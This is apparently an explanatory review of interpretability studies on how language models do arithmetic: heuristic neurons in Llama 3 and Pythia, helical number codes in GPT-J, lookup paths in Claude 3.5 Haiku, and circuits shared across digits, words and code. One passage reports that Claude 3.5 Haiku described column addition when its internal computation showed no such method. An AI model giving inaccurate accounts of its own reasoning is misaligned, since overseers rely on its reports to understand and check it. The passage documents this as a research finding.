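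Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the model gets some prompts wrong. They compared 50 correctly answered prompts with 50 incorrectly answered ones and found that, on average, more heuristic neurons were associated with the incorrect ones, so the errors don't seem to come from having too few rules. However, the total amount that these neurons added to the logit of the correct answer was slightly lower for the incorrect prompts. A neuron may fail to fire although its rule applies, or its output vector may give little support to the correct answer. Weak support is a plausible cause of the errors, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the difference was small and the sample was only 100 prompts.

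### Gradual growth in Pythia

Pythia's training checkpoints are public, so Nikankin and colleagues could follow the rules over time. They analyzed a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. For each heuristic neuron in the final model, they checked whether it already implemented the same heuristic at earlier checkpoints. The share of these neurons that did grew gradually over the whole period.

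Earlier checkpoints also contained heuristic neurons that later disappeared or changed type, but these were less important. The neurons that persisted to the end of training accounted for an average of 79 percent of all heuristic neurons' contribution at each checkpoint.

In modular addition, the rotation method had replaced memorized answers. To look for a similar change in Pythia, the researchers again removed matching heuristics, this time at every checkpoint, with 50 correctly answered prompts per operation. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at each stage of training. The model therefore depended on these neurons throughout, and nothing indicated that they had replaced an earlier mechanism.

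We would expect this pattern if arithmetic ability consists of many separately learned rules, but the evidence has gaps. The analysis begins at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, so it can't show how the ability first appeared. Individual rules could also have formed suddenly between two checkpoints, since an average over many neurons rises smoothly even if each neuron changes abruptly. Pythia is also poor at arithmetic even at the end of training, so Llama 3, which gets far more answers right, may have developed the ability differently.

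### How far the labels can be trusted

Nikankin and colleagues write on their project page that the results make an additional, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely". This inference depends partly on how they labeled the neurons. They chose the categories by looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that people tend to impose their own concepts on a model. They couldn't clearly identify a pattern in the unlabeled neurons, which may implement rules that nobody has thought of or contribute to a computation that isn't visible in single neurons.

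The threshold of 0.6 is also a matter of judgment. No one knows the true function of each neuron, so the researchers inspected examples and chose a value that balanced false matches against missed ones. A match is stronger evidence when the rule covers fewer prompts. About half of all prompts have an even second number, so a neuron whose activity had nothing to do with evenness would score about 0.5 on that rule by chance, not far below the threshold. For a particular remainder after division by 7, the chance score is only about 0.14.

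*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) later applied the same categories and threshold to three Llama 3 models, examining neurons that matter whether a problem appears in digits, words or code. In Llama3-8B, 594 of the 784 neurons for addition received a label, but only 424 of the 768 for division. Only 54 percent of the addition neurons, and 20 to 25 percent of those for the other operations, kept exactly the same labels in all three formats. These rates are still far above chance, and they suggest that the labels describe something real about the neurons but don't fully define what each one does.

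### Can narrow neurons belong to an algorithm?

Even perfect labels would leave part of the computation unexplained. Nearly four fifths of the labels that Naganna and colleagues assigned to addition neurons in Llama3-8B for prompts in digits describe the result rather than the two numbers in the prompt. For example, a neuron might fire when the result leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5. For 226 − 68, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 3, and 1 − 3 = −2, which is equivalent to 3 modulo 5. The neuron itself or earlier layers must do something like this small subtraction. The label doesn't specify the method, which could be anything from a lookup table to the rotation that other researchers have proposed for addition in GPT-J.

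Individually narrow neurons can together carry out a general method, as they do in networks that compute modular addition exactly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes a neuron in a network with modulus 66 whose activity depends only on a number's remainder after division by 6. Nikankin and colleagues' procedure could well label this neuron a remainder heuristic. The modular addition paper also proves that, under its assumptions, each first-layer neuron fires only for a limited group of related answers that includes the correct one.

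Removing some of these neurons would presumably also reduce accuracy more on the sums in their group than on other sums. The selective drops in accuracy that Nikankin and colleagues measured could therefore come from either a bag of heuristics or a general method divided among many neurons. The irregularity of Llama 3's rules is better evidence for a bag of heuristics. In the modular network, one formula describes the responses of all the neurons, and only the frequencies and starting points vary. Llama 3 mixes ranges, remainders and digit patterns with arbitrary sets such as 1, 2, 7 and 8, and many of its neurons fire for only some of the prompts their rules should cover.

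The circuit has several stages, so the rules do have some order. In the final stage, the contributions of the direct heuristics, which act independently, are summed. The indirect heuristics appear to supply information to later layers, and both kinds depend on the first MLP layer and the attention heads.

### Rules for separate digits

Some of the apparent variety of rules may come from a simpler structure. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that Llama 3 calculates the hundreds, tens and units of an answer in largely separate groups of neurons, although it reads and writes each number as a single token. They looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes between the possible sums at one digit position, such as 7 + 1 in the units, and then copied those neurons' activations from one prompt to another.

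In one example, the model should answer 578 to "347 + 231 =". The researchers replace the activations of the units group with those from "261 + 512 =", whose answer is 773. If the group controls only the last digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama3-8B, such replacements changed the answer as intended in 51 percent of additions for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were only 24, 15 and 33.5 percent. When the probabilities shifted, they moved mostly toward the answer with only the targeted digit changed.

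Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of these digit groups. In a small sample, they found a neuron for even results in the units group and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group, which fits this idea. But the idea can't explain every rule. Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons for remainders after division by numbers such as 7, 8 and 13, which depend on several digits, whereas the remainder after division by 2 or 5 depends only on the last digit.

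The digit groups do not amount to column addition either. Most of the experiments used sums without carries. When Baeumel and colleagues transferred the units-digit activations from "347 + 415 =" into "347 + 231 =", the new last digit came from 7 + 5 = 12, so column addition would carry 1 into the tens and give 582. The model's output shifted mainly toward 572, which omits the carry. Other parts of the model probably handle carries, but the researchers did not identify them. The groups also include about 60 percent of the neurons in a layer on average, compared with the 1.5 percent that Nikankin and colleagues needed, so they show where digit information is but do not isolate a small mechanism that uses it.

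### Which prompts and models the result covers

Nikankin and colleagues located their circuits using only prompts that the model answers correctly, which keeps out noise from guesses. This excludes only 3 percent of the addition prompts for Llama3-8B but 96 percent of the subtraction prompts for Pythia, and the remaining 4 percent may be unusual. The circuits therefore describe how the model succeeds, and only the small comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect prompts examines how it fails.

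How a model divides numbers into tokens may matter more. Nikankin and colleagues point out that people's methods depend on separating a number into digits, and that models with a token for each digit could lead to different conclusions. After "347 + 231 =", such a model only has to produce 5 and can leave the other digits for later forward passes. In Gemma 2 9B, which works this way, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the hundreds at this point, a group for the tens that shrinks sharply after a few layers, and none for the units. They suggest that the model uses the tens only to determine whether a carry will change the hundreds digit.

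The experiments also allow Llama 3 only one forward pass, with no written working. Nikankin and colleagues infer that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. But a model that writes out a calculation can reread the digits and carries it has already written, and repeat the same steps for each column. It could then follow a general procedure even if it used a bag of heuristics for each small sum.

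## Addition by rotation and by lookup: GPT-J and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Range and remainder neurons like those in Llama 3 could be separate rules or pieces of a single method. Two studies from early 2025 described addition in other pretrained models in different terms. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that models rotate numbers around circles, as small networks do in the Clock method for modular addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, estimates the size of a sum on one path and looks up its last digit on another.

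### Numbers on a helix

Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent numbers with Fourier features, components that rise and fall at regular intervals as the number increases. They worked mainly with a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), the model's MLP layers use low-frequency features to approximate the size of the answer, and its attention layers use high-frequency features for modular arithmetic.

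Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98 percent. They mainly analyzed GPT-J because it has a simpler type of MLP neuron.

The researchers first compared the vectors in GPT-J's residual stream for the numbers from 0 to 360, just after the first layer. The vectors showed strong repetition at intervals of 2, 5 and 10. They also had a component that increased almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns in one formula:

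helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The nine values in brackets are the number itself and its two coordinates on each of four circles. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so adding 2 to a number moves it once around the first circle, and adding 100 moves it once around the last. The matrix C, which is the same for all numbers, turns the nine values into a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream. With a single circle, the points would form an ordinary helix, where the number gives the height and the circle gives the position around the axis.

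To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on every circle. For 36 + 59, in fractions of a full turn, this gives:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum, without full turns | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | it is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | it is 95 or 195 |

The line then separates 95 from 195. In principle the line alone would be enough to add any two numbers, but it would have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but when they used it to add, it got less than 20 percent of sums below 100 right, whereas GPT-J got more than 80 percent. They tentatively suggest that the circles protect the answer against small errors in the vectors. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 95 and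 96 are a tenth of a turn apart.

### How much of GPT-J's addition the helix explains

A formula can fit the vectors well even if the model doesn't use the pattern. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum, replaced the first number's vector with the helix formula's vector for another number, and measured how much the logit of the answer for that other number rose. Using the other number's real vector raised the logit by 8.34 at the most effective layer. The helix vector, which needs only nine values, raised it by 7.21, or 86 percent as much. An approximation using the nine directions along which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09.

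Two further checks make a coincidence unlikely. A helix fitted to 80 percent of the numbers still outperformed those nine directions on the remaining 20 percent, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. The helix also did well on subtraction but worse than the nine directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. The number vectors evidently contain something else that these tasks use.

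Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through the model. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce the helix of the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. GPT-J could still complete 80 percent of the prompts when the researchers kept only about 1 percent of the neurons, 4,587 in all, and set the others to their averages. They described the input of each of these neurons with a formula made of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b, using only the four periods. Replacing the real inputs with the formula's values preserved about 75 percent of the performance.

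Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how layers 14 to 18 carry out the central step, turning the helices of 36 and 59 into the helix of 95. They suspect that the model uses the Clock's trigonometric identities, which require multiplying coordinates of the two numbers. A method like the Pizza, or a table of memorized combinations, could produce the same output, so the name "Clock" is a hypothesis about this step.

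The case is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix of the sum explains less of what happens at the last position. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method. They note that Llama has gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, and that some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama look unlike those in GPT-J. The apparent conflict between "algorithm" and "bag of heuristics" could therefore come partly from a difference between the models.

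GPT-J's mistakes fit the circular representation. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7 percent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 percent. The numbers 85, 95 and 105 are at the same points on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Only the largest circle and the line distinguish them, so a small error there is enough to shift the answer by 10. Failing to carry could also make an answer 10 too low, but such answers were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

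### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues started from the computation instead of the number vectors. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The replacement uses 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and only a small fraction of them are active at any time. For a given prompt, the researchers computed an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how much each contributes to later features and to the answer. They then removed the less important parts and grouped related features by hand.

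The graph for "36+59=" contains two main paths:

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a number near 57 | a number ending in 9 |
| Combination | about 36 plus about 60 | ending in 6 plus ending in 9 |
| Result | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The candidates ending in 5 are 85, 95, 105 and so on, and 95 is closest to 92. If the estimate is off by less than 5, the closest number with the correct last digit is the correct answer. A model that adds this way never has to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate is based on the full numbers.

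The features in the middle row work like entries in a lookup table, and Lindsey and colleagues compare them to the table of one-digit sums that people memorize. The model needs them because a feature, like a simple neuron, adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. If a feature fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, although neither equals 5. This is because the two pairs of sums contain the same first and second numbers, so they give the feature the same combined input. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't work directly from the two numbers and needs an earlier layer that recognizes particular combinations.

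Experiments at Anthropic confirmed that the paths are largely separate. When researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the features for the last digit of the sum became weaker, while those for its rough size remained mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91, so the graph doesn't predict every effect exactly.

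When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had arrived at 95, it described column addition: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The attribution graph for this conversation contained the same features as before and showed no sign of column addition. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training data but learned to add through a separate process. A model's account of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it computes the answer.

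### The same lookup features in citations and tables

Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for "ending in 6 plus ending in 9" is also active in texts that contain no written sum. One is a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation begins at minute 6, earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model has to predict that this one ends at minute 45. Another is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

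To test whether the feature affects the prediction in the citation, the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ending in 9 plus ending in 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap between circuits, because the feature has the same function in both settings. The rule is narrow in that it covers only one combination of last digits, but it applies to that combination in many kinds of text.

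The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but other features indicate that a multiplication follows. The 9 then contributes to the correct answer, 27. Lindsey and colleagues present this example as suggestive. They could not explain how the model recognizes that a citation or a table calls for addition.

### What attribution graphs leave out

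An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which reproduces the original imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues make up the difference with error nodes, which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed, so the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Changes such as the swap in the citation matter because the researchers make them in the original model.

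Another limitation is the choice of examples. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published cases are successes, which they call existence proofs. The addition study therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku has the two paths and uses them on some prompts, but it does not show what share of the model's arithmetic depends on them.

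### How a periodic code can look like a set of rules

The accounts are easier to reconcile at the level of single neurons. In an invented example, a neuron's input follows cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum, and the neuron fires only when its input is above 0.9. It fires for sums ending in 5, since those ending in 4 or 6 give only 0.81. Nikankin and colleagues would label it a rule for results ending in 5. If the period is 100 and the peak is at 95, the same threshold makes the neuron fire for sums from 88 to 102, which looks like a range rule. It would fire again from 188 upward unless its input also contained a linear term. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku could likewise correspond to the short and long periods of the helix.

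The neurons in GPT-J support this interpretation, since those that respond mainly to one period of the sum often raise and lower the logits of possible answers with the same period. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) connects the other two accounts. It found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, which match types of features from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also adds a type for remainders, such as whether the sum is even, and notes that Nikankin and colleagues had already found such neurons.

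*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though it represents months on a circle and could have moved six steps around it. When they copied the information about the answer from such a question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 percent of cases, and it never output a month.

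Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to the MLP in layer 18 and identified 28 neurons there, about 0.2 percent of the layer, that the model uses for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form groups, each of which computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The researchers also trained linear readouts on ordinary sums to find the sum's position on each circle, then used them to change that position in the calendar questions. For example, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Such changes shifted the output toward the intended answer in all the tasks. However, the researchers had to amplify the circular components tenfold, which they take as a sign that these features alone may not fully override later computation.

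At least some of Llama's apparently separate rules are thus parts of a periodic code that several tasks share. But the code doesn't account for Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for sums that begin with particular digits, which no small set of waves describes well, or for some of Llama's neurons, which respond to unrelated values such as 1, 2, 7 and 8. The quality of the code also seems to matter. *Close enough?* reports that Štefánik and colleagues found similar wave-like number codes across model families and could predict arithmetic accuracy from how closely the answer's vector followed the waves.

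Different models may still add in different ways. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that the tokenizer determines whether a periodic code develops. If an answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the resulting number vectors vary with the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. All the sums in the GPT-J and Llama studies have single-token answers.

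### Which experiments could separate the accounts

The remaining disagreement is mainly about how a model combines two numbers into one sum. A periodic code for the result is compatible with both rotation and lookup, so steering the result, as Feucht and colleagues did, can't distinguish between them. Disabling parts of the layers that produce the result could provide that evidence. If the model rotates, disabling a neuron with period 10 should weaken many combinations of last digits at once, in a pattern that follows from the formula. If the model uses a table, disabling the entry for 6 + 9 should barely affect 7 + 9.

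The test would have to cover all 100 combinations of last digits and use the model's actual neurons, not a replacement trained to keep few features active at a time. Such a replacement might split one smooth circular response into ten separate features, which would make rotation look like a lookup table. Simple neurons can respond to particular combinations under either account, so the decisive evidence would be whether one formula predicts the damage across all 100.

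Models might get the tens digit from a rough estimate or compute it separately. In the carry experiment by Baeumel and colleagues, Llama 3 8B shifted from 578 mainly toward 572. If it were picking the number ending in 2 closest to 578, it should have shifted to 582, which is only 4 away. The result suggests that Llama represents the tens digit separately, although the two methods predict the same answer for many of the prompts. A clearer test would include only prompts for which they predict different answers.

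The same researchers found that, for a given digit position, addition and subtraction share only 9 to 20 percent of their 100 most important neurons in each layer. In GPT-J, the same helix worked well for both operations. If the model they studied is similar to GPT-J in this respect, a model can represent numbers the same way for both operations while using mostly separate neurons to carry them out.

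Studies that follow the answer through the layers find intermediate stages, as both accounts predict. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained linear classifiers on the activations of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct during multi-digit addition. The structure of the problem became readable first, followed by features of the computation and the individual digits of the result, and the correct token reached the top rank only after that. Such classifiers show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model. On larger sums, the predictions were close to the right size by layer 28, but the exact answer emerged only around layers 35 to 40 and became the top prediction in the last layer, 44.

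GPT-NeoX-20B could not reliably repeat its method for combining two numbers within a single forward pass to handle a third. On problems such as "75 + 16 − 48", its accuracy was at most 12 percent. In 62 percent of the problems, at most one of the three numbers ever appeared as the top prediction after an attention layer at the last position, so the model may not have gathered all the information it needed.

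## The same sum in digits, words and code

Most of the arithmetic prompts in the experiments above consist of digits and symbols. A person who can work out 44 + 22 can also answer "forty-four plus twenty-two", because it is the same sum. A language model might turn both prompts into one internal form and apply the same rules to it. Or it might have learned separate rules for each format, which would make its heuristics even narrower than they look.

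Models don't handle all formats equally well. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, arithmetic problems in 20 less common numeral scripts, such as Thai and Devanagari. Accuracy was about 66 to 87 percent lower on average than with ordinary digits. The models could do the sums in ordinary digits and could convert most of the numerals into them when asked, but they often failed to combine the two skills.

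### Four formats in 13 models

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside 13 base models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. They used 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with two or three numbers of two or three digits. They presented every problem in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, each time after one solved example in the same format.

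To find a circuit for each format, the researchers paired each problem with a version that swaps plus and minus, such as 44 − 22 for 44 + 22. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron at the last position contributes to this difference:

preference = log P(answer to 44 + 22) − log P(answer to 44 − 22)

Both answers are what the model gives, whether right or wrong. If it answers "seventy" to "forty-four plus twenty-two", the method looks for the neurons that produce "seventy". This matters in Italian, where most answers are wrong and a circuit for the correct answer would describe something the model doesn't do. The circuit for a format is the 1 percent of neurons with the highest average scores.

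| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digit circuit | Correlation of overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.145 share only about a quarter of their neurons. Two random selections of 1 percent of the neurons would overlap by only about 0.005, so even the Italian circuits share far more neurons with the digit circuits than chance would produce.

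Models whose English circuit overlaps more with their digit circuit also tend to be better at sums in English. But the sample is small, with only thirteen models, and several belong to the same family. Models that are better in general might have both more overlap and higher accuracy, without one causing the other.

### Why using the digit circuit doesn't guarantee success

Comparing problems within a single model avoids this difficulty. For each problem written in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit, a total they call the loading. Solved problems had significantly higher loadings than unsolved ones in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlations between loading and success were moderate, at 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29 respectively.

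A model almost always gets the answer wrong when it barely uses its digit circuit. It is right more often when it uses the circuit heavily, but it still makes many mistakes.

We would expect this if the digit circuit performs only part of the task. A model that reads the Italian "settantadue" (72) as 62 could add correctly and still give the wrong sum. It could also compute the right sum and then fail to express it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar gap when they asked models with 7 to 8 billion weights which of two numbers is larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. A simple classifier could read the correct answer from the models' activations more than 90 percent of the time, but the models gave it only 50 to 70 percent of the time.

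Attribution scores are estimates, so de Varda and colleagues also patched the real activations. They copied the digit circuit's activations from the original problem into the version with the opposite signs, and measured how far this restored the preference for the original answer. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the effect was larger for problems the model solved than for problems it got wrong. Random sets of neurons predicted success much less well.

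Loading might partly measure how confident a model is. In English, Llama-3.1-8B's uncertainty about the next token explained about as much of the variation in success as loading did, and in Spanish and Italian it explained considerably more. Loading still added information in all three languages.

In a further test on Llama-3.1-8B, De Varda and colleagues drew samples in which the model had solved 80 percent of the problems in each format. The circuit from any format, not just digits, then predicted success in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. The formats therefore appear to share neurons to different degrees. The researchers point out that they don't know what these neurons compute, so the result doesn't establish a shared algorithm.

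### Reading the problem before computing the answer

Two earlier studies of Llama-3-8B help locate the differences between formats. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) traces simple word problems through the model's layers. At the last position, the operation (for example, addition if someone buys apples and subtraction if someone eats them) appears around layers 13 and 14. The numbers arrive at layers 15 and 16, and the MLP layers start computing the answer at layer 18.

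Cheng and colleagues tested whether the model represents the operation independently of the wording. They gave it a story with letters instead of numbers, whose answer is x − y, and copied its state at one layer into its run on another story, such as one that calls for 5 + 3. From layer 13 on, this made the answer to 5 − 3 more likely, and at layer 15 that answer overtook the original one. The method worked even when the two stories had unrelated wording, and it could also transfer multiplication and division. The model evidently represents the operation in a way that many word problems share, and combines it with the numbers in a later step.

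In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much communication between positions the model needs. Up to layer 14, they replaced the state at each position with an average over prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere, so no position had information about the numbers at other positions. They then let the last position receive information from the others only in layers 15 and 16, after which it had to finish the computation alone.

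This reduced model correctly answered every prompt like "The sum of 44 and 22 is" that the full model had answered correctly. But on short stories about cookies and on Python code, it preserved at most 2 percent of the full model's correct answers, even though the full model solves over 99 percent of these prompts. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that these formats need additional components to interpret the text. The averaging varied only the numbers, so the words that indicate addition or subtraction should have remained intact. The numbers may have to take a longer route in these formats, perhaps through the word "cookies" or the name of a Python variable.

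### Neurons that all three formats use

Naganna and colleagues studied the later stage, from layer 16 on, in Llama3-8B and two smaller Llama models. They presented the four arithmetic operations as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each operation and format, they collected 200 prompts that the model answers correctly. They used half to find the important MLP neurons at the last position and the other half to test those neurons.

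Overlap between the three circuits was highest when they contained only the most important neurons, about 50 to 100 per layer, and it fell when the researchers included less important ones. Many of the shared neurons fit Nikankin and colleagues' heuristic types.

The researchers then set all the other MLP neurons in these layers to their average activations and left the attention heads and earlier layers intact. For addition and subtraction, circuits of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance. Performance on multiplication and division recovered more slowly as the circuits grew. Removing only the shared neurons quickly reduced performance in every format, but removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

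Naganna and colleagues also tried to correct the model's mistakes. If the model solved a word problem that required 144 + 322, for example, but got the same sum wrong in symbols, they copied the activations of the shared neurons at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions, whether the successful run was a word problem or code. It corrected 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. For division, the rate was about 90 percent with activations from word problems but varied more with activations from code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

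### Does the transplant carry the answer?

Naganna and colleagues conclude that a model fails in one format because the shared neurons have the wrong activations, not because that format uses a different circuit. The repairs are weak evidence for this because the copied activations may already contain the answer. From layer 19 on, a classifier could read the answer from the residual stream in most cases, and the repairs copy activations at that layer and all later ones. Most of the heuristic labels for the addition neurons also describe the result.

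If a neuron raises the logit of 466 at the end of a word problem, making it fire after "144 + 322 =" will raise that logit too, because its output vector is fixed. The transplant could therefore correct the answer even if the model normally used other neurons for sums in symbols. The comparison with random neurons rules out that any disturbance of this size would help, but it doesn't address this objection.

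The experimental design also includes transplants from problems with different numbers, but the written results compare the matching transplants only with random neurons. Even if the mismatched transplants never repaired an answer, both explanations would remain possible, because those transplants supply the wrong numbers as well as the wrong result. It would be more useful to measure how often the model gives the answer to the problem that supplied the activations. Copying activations only from layers 16 to 18, before the answer is easy to read, would also be a stricter test.

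Removing the same neurons makes the model worse at sums in all three formats, which is better evidence that it calculates with some of the same neurons in each. But the answer is a number in every format, so some of these neurons might help the model produce numbers whether or not there is anything to calculate.

### Separating calculation from number vocabulary

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compares ten tasks in five models. Some tasks use the same expressions as the arithmetic tasks but require no calculation, such as spelling out "2 * 12 + 3" as "two times twelve plus three". The paper defines each circuit as the 2.5 percent of connections between attention heads and MLP layers with the highest attribution scores.

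They then tested each circuit on the other tasks. Connections in the circuit kept their normal activations, and all other connections received activations from a prompt with a different answer. The result is a faithfulness score, on which 1 stands for the full model and 0 for a run on the other prompt. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Circuit taken from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | Verb agreement |
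|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuits for sums in digits and sums in words are almost interchangeable, although one task requires an answer such as "27" and the other "twenty-seven". Neither circuit helps the model choose between "is" and "are". Kisako and colleagues conclude that circuits group mainly by arithmetic or linguistic ability, not by vocabulary.

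The separation is less clear among the tasks that involve numbers. The spelling circuit scores 0.48 on sums in digits, four fifths of the digit circuit's own score. Much of what the digit circuit does may therefore be reading numbers and symbols. Kisako and colleagues suspect that circuits of a fixed size include connections that spelling doesn't need. When they instead used the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuit was less useful for calculation.

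In another task, the model must say which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. The circuit for this task scores only 0.24 on sums in digits, the same as the circuit for verb agreement. A model that worked through an expression in the usual order would need this step, so the researchers suggest that the models may process several terms at once or use heuristics. The models might also work out the order differently when calculating than when asked about it.

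### Why the studies find different amounts of sharing

De Varda and colleagues wrote the numbers as words, so the models had to assemble each number from several tokens. Naganna and colleagues kept the numbers in digits, which Llama reads as single tokens even in stories and code. Kisako and colleagues also used number words, but no number was above 50 and every answer was below 200. Qwen3-8B solved 77 percent of these sums in words, so its circuit mostly reflects successful calculation.

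The choice of prompts also matters. Naganna and colleagues searched for neurons only in prompts with correct answers, while de Varda and colleagues included the many failures in each language. A model that guesses in Italian may not be adding, which would lower the overlap even if the model has no separate method for Italian addition. In Llama-3.1-8B, a digit circuit based only on solved problems predicted success in words as well as one based on all problems. A circuit based only on failures predicted almost nothing, but it came from just 400 problems and may have been less precise.

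The size of the shared parts also affects the strength of the evidence. Shared connections, like shared whole components, are weaker evidence of shared rules than shared neurons are, because one connection can carry different information in different tasks.

The most plausible account is that the formats differ mainly in how the model extracts the numbers and the operation, and that the model then uses many of the same narrow rules to produce the result. If so, a model that learns to read Italian number words more reliably could improve on many Italian sums at once, because it already has the rules for adding. None of these studies followed the shared neurons during training to see whether this happens.

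## Othello: tracking a board with many local rules

A model following a board game from a list of moves must track a position that changes with every move, whereas adding two numbers requires combining the inputs only once. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves and found that it represents the board. Later work suggests that the model computes this representation using many narrow rules.

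In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if the new disc and another disc of the same color enclose an unbroken line of opposing discs, in any direction. The player then turns over the enclosed discs. The game starts with four discs in the center, so 60 squares remain.

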